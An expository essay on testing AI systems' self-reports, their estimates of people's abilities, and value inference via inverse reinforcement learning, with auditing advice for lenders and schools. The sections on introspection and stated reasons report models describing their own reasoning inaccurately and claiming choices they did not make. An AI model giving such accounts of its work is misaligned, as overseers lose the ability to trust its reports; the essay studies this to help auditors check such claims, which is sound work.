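Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its behaviour by self-simulation, which means it internally produces the answer it would give and then reads off the feature it was asked about. A system could use the same shortcut for people, working out what it would do in the borrower's position and expecting her to do that.

No one seems to have tested this hypothesis directly. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicts people will take the better gamble far more often than they do. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but also with the explanation that LLMs learn from edited text. LLMs' estimates of how difficult a question is for people appear unrelated to the LLMs' own mistakes, which is some evidence against the hypothesis.

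A variation on the changed-behaviour experiment could help settle the question. Researchers could train a model to leave its own bills unpaid until a reminder comes, and then ask it what borrowers do. They would also need to train a comparison model on the same choices, but describe them as a stranger's. If only the first model expected other borrowers to wait for a reminder, it would probably be basing that expectation on its own behaviour.

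### Detecting an injected concept

Reports about internal states are the hardest to check because there is usually nothing to compare them with. An LLM processes text by passing lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested such reports by putting known concepts into the activations of Claude models and asking the models whether they noticed anything. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

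Lindsey isolated a concept such as bread by recording a model's activations when it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activations while it read a prompt explaining that researchers might inject a thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written about bread could infer the injection from its own text.

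Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Lindsey warns that the model may invent the details it adds, such as how the injected thought feels.

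In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the cause of these reports in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. They found features, or patterns of activity, that produce "no" as the default answer, and others that respond to disturbances in the activations and suppress that default. Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers, so a model can detect a disturbance without identifying it.

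The ability to tell injections from ordinary trials comes from post-training. Gemma's base model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published every stage of its training, false reports fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Post-training also hides part of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the component of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. So a model's report that nothing is unusual may reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

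### Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's critique

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that such experiments show less than they seem to. It sets two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the system represents something about its own state, for instance that its answer was a guess. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations' overall size passes a limit would detect many injections without meeting the second condition.

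Singh and colleagues re-examined two earlier experiments for evidence of privileged access. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had divided sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words alone, before the model's layers had processed them, and the classifier sorted the sentences at least as well as the model did. When the groups no longer depended on the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the larger group.

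In the other experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models prompts containing a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and asked them to predict how strongly a fact they knew competed with that claim inside the network. A classifier given only words like "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the models in all four comparisons. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and theirs from 42% to 54%. These results show that a model could do both tasks without using information about its own internal state, but they don't show that the models did so.

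Lindsey's experiment meets the requirement of privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. But "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials, so the model's reports could have tracked either one. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition they call "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but nobody alters its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injection in this condition too.

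Singh and colleagues then asked the models whether there had been an injection, a manipulated prompt or no intervention. Llama performed near chance and picked injection too often, while Qwen was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed when given the three options. These models' reports seem to depend on whether something is odd rather than on whether someone altered the activations.

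Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, and they do not claim that LLMs are incapable of introspection. They accept that passing their three-way test would not prove second-order computation, and they have no direct test for it. By their standard, Binder and colleagues' models may have privileged access, but a model can simulate its answer and read off a feature of that answer without representing its own state.

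### Replies and later results

Another of Lindsey's experiments partly answers the critique. Claude models read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated word, and they could both copy out the sentence and name the injected word more often than chance, so they evidently kept the text and the injection partly separate. But the prompt specified which of the two to report, and following that instruction is easier than working out where a disturbance came from.

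Macar and colleagues' results make it unlikely that detection is just a tendency to answer yes. In 23% of the pairs they tested from readily detected concepts, a change to the activations and its exact opposite both led the model to report an injection. But a mechanism that responds to many kinds of disturbance could equally be a general detector of anything unusual, as Singh and colleagues suspect.

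Yes-or-no questions remain a weak basis for these claims. Lindsey found that injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) cites other work in which injections did push models towards yes. Ferrara also asks whether an outside model that reads the same output would do as well. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) examines the problem in models that process images. It injects a concept while the model processes a plain grey picture, and scores separately whether the model reports the injection, names the concept, or claims to see it.

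Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a simple classifier could identify the sentence from the activations 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were no better than chance (11.1%). By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. When the disturbance was in a different layer, its accuracy was 37.7%.

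So a network can contain information about its own state that it does not report. Rubin and colleagues also point out that the classifier found the answer easily, doing better than chance even in an untrained network. They conclude that a model's ability to report something so easy to detect does not show that it can report anything else about its workings. Even if a lender's system can report a planted word, that does not show it can explain why it turned down a borrower.

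### Stated reasons and actual ones

The best evidence that LLMs can report their reasons comes from Plunkett and colleagues, whose experiment Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose products for 100 fictional people. Each person had randomly assigned weights for five product features, and the models saw example choices but never the weights. The models later reported how much each feature counted, and their reports correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. After the models practiced reporting, the correlations rose to about 0.75.

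Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) show in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that a model can make good decisions and still describe them inaccurately. They gave a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 similar training and tested it at two stages. At the earlier stage, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. At the later stage, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. Someone who looked only at its choices would have rated the two versions about the same. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the choices were good but the reports correlated negatively with them.

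Atkinson and colleagues also distinguished models that report accurately from models that don't, without reading their reports. They measured how much each part of the network they had trained contributed to choosing and to reporting. Across 32 pairs of models, the two patterns were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The test requires access to the model's internals, which a lender using a commercial system rarely has, and so far it covers only artificial preferences about consumer goods.

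An experiment by Lindsey shows how a model can claim a choice it did not make. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" where it made no sense in one of Opus 4.1's answers, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. People invent explanations for their own behaviour too, as Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977, so replacing an LLM's account with a loan officer's does not remove the problem.

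### What an auditor can do now

An auditor can check a system's claims about its ability against past cases with known outcomes. She records each verdict and the system's stated confidence without showing it the outcome, then compares confidence with accuracy. If 80 of 100 verdicts given with 90% confidence are right, the true accuracy probably lies between 71% and 87%, so the system is overconfident. If the system assesses loan applicants, she should test it with the lender's own files and prompts, because good calibration in grading essays may not carry over to loans. She should repeat the test for each new version of the model.

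An auditor can test a system's claims about its own tendencies by asking it to predict what it would do in a case and then running the case, as Binder and colleagues did. Suppose a system predicts that it would keep 95% of its verdicts if a loan officer objected. The officer then objects to 200 verdicts without giving new evidence, and the system changes 60 of them. The lender should plan on the measured rate of 70%, and the gap between prediction and measurement is a reason to distrust the system's other claims about itself.

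An auditor should not treat a system's stated reason as evidence of its actual one. If the system cites two missed payments as its reason for refusing a loan, she can run the earlier test with paired files, one with the missed payments and one without. An unchanged verdict in one pair does not prove the explanation false, because the borrower's low income might have been enough for a refusal by itself. So she has to vary several facts, separately and together, across many files. She can then estimate how much each fact affects the verdict and compare this with the system's account, much as Plunkett and colleagues did.

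A stated reason can still be useful as an argument. A loan officer can check whether the borrower missed two payments and decide whether that justifies a refusal. If it does, she can give it to the borrower as her own reason, even though the system may have relied on something else.

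## Testing its estimates of what people can do

A wrong answer is weak evidence about a student until the assessor knows how other students did on the same question. Her mistake suggests that she has missed something basic if nine in ten of them got it right, but it suggests almost nothing if only one in ten did. The same applies to an employee who takes four hours to write a report, or a borrower who miscalculates the interest on a loan. To judge ability, a system needs a model of how well people in general do the task, and an error in that model affects its judgement of every individual.

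Researchers have used gambles, guessing games and exam questions to test LLMs' forward models of ability. The exam evidence is the most useful to an assessor because it compares the LLMs' estimates directly with real students' results.

### Gambles and expected value

The gambling experiment by Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered. The models had to predict what a participant would choose. A problem of this kind might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so both of these options have an expected value of $5.

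GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions of people's choices followed the rule of taking the higher expected value far more closely than people do. The predictions were still informative about people, with a correlation of 0.61 with their actual choices. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest such correlation of the five models, at 0.64. More capable models mostly followed the rule more closely. The correlation between predictions and the rule was 0.57 for Llama 3 8B, 0.80 for Llama 3 70B and 0.94 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.48 for people's own choices.

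The result depends on whether the model reasons step by step. Without such reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated only 0.28 with the rule, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason about what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had actually chosen. So GPT-4o could predict less rational choices, but it predicted them for monkeys rather than for people.

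Choosing an option with a lower expected value is not always a mistake. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, but may simply dislike risk. The experiment shows that the models were wrong about what people do, but not how much of the error came from overrating people's reasoning and how much from overlooking their dislike of risk.

All five models date from 2024, so the same figures may not hold for current systems. The 2026 studies by Binz, Shapira and their colleagues compared base models with post-trained ones, so they didn't test whether the figures still hold. An auditor can repeat the original test on a newer system, though the gambles may be in that system's training data.

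Asking a manager whether the system's judgements seem right is a poor substitute for such a test, because she is likely to share its errors. GPT-4o closely matched people in how it read other people's choices between sweets. When the choices were between electric shocks, people's rankings departed further from the rational models, but GPT-4o's ranking still correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with any of those models (0.74 at most).

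### Guessing what other people will guess

In the guess-the-number game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so 33 is a good guess. If the others have worked this out, 22 is better, and if they have worked that out too, 15 is better. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the game's equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own number. Most people stop after a step or two, so a player who wants to win has to estimate how far the others will get.

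In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) repeated 16 published experiments on this game with an LLM in place of one player. They tested five models from 2024, asking each for a number 50 times per experiment. Four usually picked lower numbers than people had, while Llama 3.1 8B tended to pick higher ones. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that LLMs tend to overestimate their opponents. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that the models often lose because they play "too smart".

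However, a model can pick a lower number than people do without overestimating them. A player who knew exactly what the others would pick would also go lower, because the winning number is only a fraction of their average. It is fairer to compare the model's guess with the winning number, as the table does for the four 18-player experiments in which Alekseenko and colleagues report people's average guess. The table estimates the winning number by multiplying that average by the target fraction, ignoring the small effect of the model's own guess.

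| Opponents and target | People's average | Winning number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Audience at game theory conferences, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

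All four models guessed too low against the conference audience. If GPT-4o's guess of 5.9 was its best reply to the average it expected, it expected about 9 from people who averaged 19. Against students, all four models guessed too low in one experiment, but three of them guessed too high in the one with economics students, as if they had underestimated their opponents. The claim that LLMs overestimate people is therefore better supported for experts than for students.

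The models did adjust to descriptions of their opponents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked 6.7 on average against people with high scores on a test of reflective thinking and 41.9 against people with low scores. It was right to go lower against high scorers, who do pick lower numbers. GPT-4o picked 22.2 on average against opponents in a neutral mood and 31.0 against sad ones, although the original experiment had found that sadness made no significant difference to how people played.

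### Why a model's play reveals little about its expectations

A player's number depends both on what she expects from the others and on whether she can work out the best reply. The two-player version separates these factors because 0 is a best reply to any number. The lower number always wins, since two-thirds of the average is closer to it than to the higher one. GPT-4o still averaged 24.1 against a first-year student. It failed to analyse the game, so its average is not reliable evidence of how it rates students' ability. Many people make the same mistake, and in the original experiment only 10% of students and 37% of conference participants picked 0.

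GPT-4o's explanations show the same problem. In one, it predicted that students would pick numbers between 20 and 30, then picked 22 itself. If it had acted on its prediction, it would have picked a number below 20.

The instructions also affect the answer. Alekseenko and colleagues told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. In one answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described itself as someone with a low score for reflective thinking who goes with a first instinct, and picked 35. It may have been acting as that person instead of predicting what similar people would do.

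Lee and Kader (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, conclude nearly the opposite, that most LLMs reason less deeply than people. They asked six models for a number 100 times each and estimated how many steps of reasoning the answers reflected. The usual estimate for people across many games is about 1.5. With 11 players and a target of two-thirds, three older models scored below 1. GPT-4 scored 2.4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.9, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 4.4.

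When Lee and Kader changed the target to half the average, GPT-4's score fell to 0.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 1.5 and o1-preview's to 3.0. A stable expectation of how deeply other people reason should not shrink by three-quarters because the target changed from two-thirds to a half. Every model did poorly when the target was four-thirds of the average, which makes the reasoning lead up to 100. Lee and Kader suspect that the models had mostly read about versions in which the numbers go down, and if so, some of the good scores reflect memory of a famous game.

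The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in both it went further than people in the standard version of the game. Lee and Kader base their conclusion mainly on the older models and the altered versions of the game.

Other studies of this kind should copy one of the checks used here. Before the game, the researchers told each model what the other players had picked and asked for the best reply. In the standard version, GPT-3.5 gave a suitable answer only 8% of the time, so its numbers in the game don't reliably show what it expected the other players to pick. The other five models passed, so their numbers can't be explained by an inability to work out the best reply, but role-play and memory remain possible explanations.

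A simpler test would be to ask the model what average it expects from a particular group, without having it play, and compare the answer with the recorded average. An assessor needs this kind of estimate, and researchers have tested such estimates on a large scale with exam questions.

### Which questions will students find hard?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of 4,183 exam questions, which examiners had already measured by giving the questions to real students. The models saw the correct answers, so they did not have to solve the questions first. Li and colleagues then compared each model's ranking with the students' results using rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

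| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing (US college admission) | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average of the four exams | | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation. GPT-5 is newer and answered more of the questions correctly (about 95%, against 91%), but it judged their difficulty less well on three of the four exams. The correlations are low. If difficulty roughly follows a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.28 will pick the harder of two random questions about 59% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.44 will do so about 65% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

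The models did worst on the medical exam, probably because the difficulty of a factual question depends on whether students learned the fact, which the wording does not show. In a maths problem, more of the difficulty is visible on the page, for instance in the number of steps.

The models also rated most questions within a narrow range near the easy end of the scale, though the real difficulties varied widely. Rank correlation does not measure this error because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

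The models agreed with one another more than with the students' results, and the more capable ones agreed with one another most. If a school asks three LLMs whether a question is easy and they all give the same answer, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Combining models helped only where many of them estimated difficulty fairly well. On SAT maths, combining the best 14 models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding weaker ones lowered it again. On the medical exam, adding weaker models made the estimates worse from the start.

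### A model's own mistakes as a guide

A system might instead judge how hard a question is by whether it answers the question correctly itself. Li and colleagues tested this by having the models sit the exams and calculating each question's difficulty from their mistakes, as if the models were students. The results had correlations of 0.13 to 0.39 with the difficulty for real students. That is about the same as for the average model's stated ratings and worse only than for the best models' ratings, although Li and colleagues call it even worse than the stated ratings.

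The method fails mainly because too few questions are difficult for the models. More than 90% of them solved 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest. The gap between models and people is wider for newer models. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave people and models Dutch puzzles in which three clues lead to one word. Three people attempted each of 200 puzzles, and all three failed on 43 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 72.5% of those 43.

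Some tasks are easy for people but hard for models. In *Spelling Bee*, a *New York Times* puzzle, solvers make words from seven letters. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared three families of models with data from 10,000 solvers per puzzle. Between 83% and 91% of solvers found "data", "loll" and "acai", though some may have used the available hints. The models missed these words 94% to 98% of the time. A system that judged difficulty by its own failures would give a solver too much credit for finding "loll". It would also give a medical student too little credit for a diagnosis that is hard for people but easy for the system.

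### Asking a model to act as a weaker student

When Li and colleagues told models to act as weak, average or strong students, the models' exam scores typically changed by less than one percentage point, so the instruction did little to correct for models knowing too much. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the medical questions without a role and 96.0% as a weak student. If a school set its pass mark at the score an LLM got as a weak student, a large part of the class would fail.

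Roles also affected the difficulty ratings erratically, improving some and worsening others. Averaging the ratings from all the roles worked better, raising the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51 and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise rather than to the models simulating students. One could check whether the roles contribute anything by averaging several ratings made without a role and seeing if the gain is the same.

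The test covered only a simple form of role-play, with instructions that contained little about what a weak student is like and no examples of real students' mistakes. Li and colleagues leave open whether such examples, or training on students' answers, would help.

### Do models project their own difficulties onto people?

If a system uses itself as a template for people, as the previous section suggested it might, it should rate the questions it gets wrong as harder for students than the ones it gets right. Li and colleagues paired random questions that a model got wrong with random ones it got right, and measured how often it rated the first as harder. A rate of 50% would mean no relation between a model's errors and its difficulty ratings. The average over all models was 56%, and most were between 50% and 60%.

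This is evidence against the simplest form of projection, in which a model rates questions as hard when it gets them wrong. GPT-5 is an exception, with an average of 67% and scores of 73% on the Cambridge questions and 72% on SAT reading and writing. Even these figures do not establish projection, because some questions are hard for both students and models. A model that accurately estimated difficulty for students, without drawing on its own performance, would also tend to give high difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong.

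This test would also miss some forms of projection. A model that finds nearly everything easy may assume that students do too, and so underestimate the difficulty of all the questions by about the same amount. The comparison between right and wrong answers would not change, but the ratings would cluster near the easy end, as the actual ratings did. Whether a model answers correctly is also a crude measure of how difficult it finds a question. GPT-5 got only about 32 of the 1,338 SAT reading and writing questions wrong, and may have found some of the rest much harder than others.

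A model could also project a mistaken view of its own abilities onto people. The experiments on introspection give little reason to think that models can predict which tasks they will fail, and in this experiment the models could see the correct answer, which may have made a question look easier than it was. A model that wrongly expects to solve a question, and assumes that students will solve it too, is projecting, even though its estimate is unrelated to its actual mistakes.

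A better test would compare each model's difficulty ratings with its own mistakes and with those of equally capable models. If a model's own mistakes predicted its ratings better than the other models' mistakes did, projection would be the likely explanation. Li and colleagues' finding rules out a strong link between most models' mistakes and their ratings, but it doesn't rule out projection in general.

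### How underrating a test lowers a student's score

The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, shows how an error about difficulty becomes an error about a person. It gives the probability that a student answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the probability of success depends only on the gap between them. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when ability is one point higher than difficulty, and 27% when ability is one point lower.

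Suppose a student answers 10 of 20 questions correctly, and each question has a difficulty of 1. Since she gets half right, the best estimate of her ability is also 1. A system that puts the difficulty at 0 will rate her ability at 0. Suppose it then predicts how she will do on another question, which it correctly rates at a difficulty of 1 because examiners have published the figure. It will give her a 27% chance of success, when the right figure is 50%.

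If the system also underrated the new question by one point, the two errors would cancel and it would correctly predict 50%. A developer can therefore report accurate predictions on one kind of question while the system underrates every student. The error becomes apparent when someone compares the student's rating with a fixed pass mark or with the rating of a student who sat a different test. An equally able classmate who got half of the questions right on a correctly rated test of difficulty 1 would receive a rating of 1 and seem more able than the student.

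Asking more questions of the same kind would only make the system more confident in a wrong rating. With 20 questions, the system would put the student's ability between about −0.9 and 0.9, with 95% confidence. If she answered half of 80 such questions correctly, the range would shrink to between about −0.4 and 0.4. Her true ability of 1 lies outside both ranges.

Now suppose that the average student also has an ability of 1. The system expects such a student to get 73% of these questions right. Our student gets 50%, exactly what an average student really gets, and so looks weak. If abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the system places her at the 16th percentile instead of the 50th. A high opinion of students in general has produced a low opinion of this one. (It can also make a careless slip look deliberate.)

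A system can also rate the questions correctly but overestimate the students, which has a similar effect. Suppose it assumes that the average ability is 2, with the same spread. It starts by rating our student at 2, then revises this to about 1.2 after she gets 10 of the 20 questions right. Her new rating is slightly too high, but well below the average it assumes. Both mistakes make her look worse than her classmates, but only underrating the difficulty makes her own rating too low.

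Li and colleagues interpret their models' low difficulty ratings as a sign that the models overestimate students, but a model could also rate a question "easy" because it misjudges the question. Fixing the first mistake requires better figures for the students, while fixing the second requires better figures for the questions.

### Comparing estimates with field data

An auditor can test a system's estimates against records of how real people did on the same tasks before anyone relies on its ratings. She needs results on at least 100 tasks like those in the assessment, from people like those the system will assess, because a question that medical students find easy may be hard for nurses. If 200 people attempted each task, the recorded success rates will usually be within seven percentage points of the true ones. Unpublished tasks are better, since an LLM may have read the results of published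 ones.

For each task, she asks the system what percentage of these people would succeed. Percentages are better than labels such as "easy" because she can compare them directly with the records. She should use the same prompt and settings as in the real assessment, because Liu and colleagues got very different predictions from the same model depending on whether it reasoned step by step.

She then checks the order of the estimates and their level separately. The invented figures below show why.

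| Question | Students who got it right | System's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 86% |
| B | 50% | 73% |
| C | 30% | 54% |

The system has the order exactly right, so its rank correlation is 1, and an auditor who looked only at that number would approve it. But its estimates average 71%, while the real success rates average 50%. Each estimate is wrong by one point on the Rasch scale, the same error that lowered the student's rating from 1 to 0.

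She should also compare the system's average error with that of a much simpler method, such as predicting last year's average success rate for every question. If the system does no better, its estimates for individual questions are not worth using. Teachers' estimates are another useful comparison, because teachers would probably make the estimates if the system didn't.

The auditor next tests the system's ratings of people. She takes the answer sheets of 200 past students and calculates each student's ability from the measured difficulties of the questions. She then has the system rate the same students and counts how many would pass on one rating and fail on the other. Students near the pass mark matter most, since a small error can change their result.

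If the LLM's estimates put the questions in the right order of difficulty but are all off by about the same amount, she can subtract that amount, provided she works it out on half of the questions and checks it on the other half. If the order is wrong, no single correction will help, and the school should use measured difficulties instead. New questions don't have measured difficulties, which is why examiners would like an LLM to estimate them. The school can measure them by including a few new questions in a live exam without counting them towards the mark, and use the questions once enough students have answered.

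A lender can test the system's estimate of forgetfulness in the same way. It asks the system what percentage of borrowers with enough money in their accounts pay on time without a reminder, then checks the answer against its records. If the system estimates 98% and the true figure is 85%, it predicts 2 late payers in every 100 such borrowers when there are really 15. It will then treat forgetting as rarer than it is, and favor a worse explanation for a late payment.

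## Testing its inferences about what people value

If a borrower had the money and remembered the bill but still didn't pay it, the lender wants to know what she cared about more. The lender could ask her in a survey, but a system that infers the answer from her behaviour needs a rule that connects choices to values.

### Inferring a preference from a 60/40 split

The usual rule is noisy rationality, which turns the assumption that people choose better options more often into a formula:

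P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The number β describes how consistently a person chooses what she values more. If β is 0 she picks at random, and if it is very high she almost always takes the best option. With only two options, the formula gives the difference in value from how often she picks each:

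value gap = ln(share of first option ÷ share of second option) ÷ β

Suppose a customer spends her spare money at the end of the month 60% of the time and saves it 40% of the time. The natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 40 is 0.41. If β is 1, she values spending 0.41 more than saving. If β is 0.2, the gap is 2.03, five times as large, although her behaviour is the same.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that a system with the wrong β still ranks a person's possible courses of action correctly if the rest of its model is right. But the system can get comparisons between people wrong. If a careful customer and a hurried one both split their choices 60/40 between two options, the hurried one may care five times as much about spending, and a bank that assumes the same β for both will miss this difference.

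A systematic error does more damage. Suppose another customer values saving at 3 and spending at 2, but halves the value of anything that comes later. The benefit of spending comes now and the benefit of saving comes later, so she compares 2 with 1.5 when she decides. If she makes no random errors, she always spends. A system whose model lacks this bias will wrongly conclude that she values spending more, and each further month of data will make it more confident.

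She may simply care more about the present. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that her behaviour alone cannot show whether the halving is a bias or a preference, so calling it a bias is an assumption about her.

### Actions, beliefs and plans missing from the record

A record can misdescribe what a person did. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels actions in videos will record a blow, and an IRL system will treat it as a choice that reveals the pilot's values. Bank records have the same weakness if they don't distinguish a payment the customer decided to make from one that went out automatically.

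A record also leaves out what the person believed. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may think it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want one of its side effects. Each explanation leads to a different conclusion about what she values.

Procrastination is harder to interpret because it unfolds over time. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or relax, and the system has to infer how much finishing the task is worth to her. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller.

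After six days of watching her relax, a system that assumed rational choice with random errors had wrongly become very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it on the ninth day, the system attributed the whole sequence to randomness, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. Steinhardt and Evans also tried a system that allowed that she might give too much weight to the present, and it never became confident that she did not care.

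A system can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what that person values. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A system that models her as enjoying boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A system that models her goal correctly but gets two days wrong is right on only 98, so a developer who chose between them on accuracy would pick the one that is wrong about her values.

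Steinhardt and Evans discuss the objection that a system that understands the goal should make up for this by predicting finer details of how she works. They call it reasonable, but point out that such expectations have failed before. Linguists expected models built on grammatical structure to predict text best, but simpler models that ignored this structure did better.

Longer records would help, but companies mostly have short records of many people. Their long records often cover only what people do online. Such a record may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she was preparing for.

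### Options the person did not have

The sum in the noisy-rationality formula covers every option the person had, and the system has to assume what those options were. If she had only one, the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever she values, so her choice is no evidence of her values.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she compared both packets will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

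Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four small grid worlds. A person demonstrates a route past patches of lava, and a robot infers from it how much she minds the lava and the time taken. They measured how much reward, judged by the person's true values, the robot lost because it was wrong about which routes were open to her. A negative loss means the error happened to help.

| Was the best route open to her? | Routes the robot assumed she had | Average loss |
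|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some extra | 2.06 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so a typical error did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

Such a disaster can happen when a system is wrong about which loans a borrower could get. A borrower rejected by cheaper lenders has to choose between loans at 35% and 40% interest, and takes the one at 35%. A system that assumes her options were 10%, 20% and 35% will conclude that she likes paying interest, because she chose the highest rate. If it also counted the 40% loan among her options, it would have at least some evidence that she dislikes high rates.

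Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options. That makes a complete reversal less likely, but it does not prevent the mistake about the peanuts. They also drew the options in these experiments at random, but people's real options are not random. When they tried one realistic bias, in which people consider only routes that end at the goal, the loss was 0.67. For a lender, a simpler remedy is to ask the borrower what other offers she had.

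### Can a slightly wrong model give badly wrong values?

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical study from 2024, argues that designers will never completely remove errors from their models of people, except possibly in very narrow domains. A user therefore needs to know whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred values.

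Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out exactly which errors a model tolerates. They call a model robust to a bias if a system using it always infers nearly the right values from people with the bias. The model must also work for people without the bias, and it must not treat anything biased people do as impossible.

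Noisy rationality meets this standard only if a biased person behaves exactly as an unbiased person with nearly the same values would. The short-sighted customer fails this test because she values saving at 3 and spending at 2, but behaves like an unbiased person who values saving at 1.5 and spending at 2.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two sets of values on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that for noisy rationality, and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with values, an arbitrarily small error about behaviour can produce a distance close to 1 between the inferred values and the true ones.

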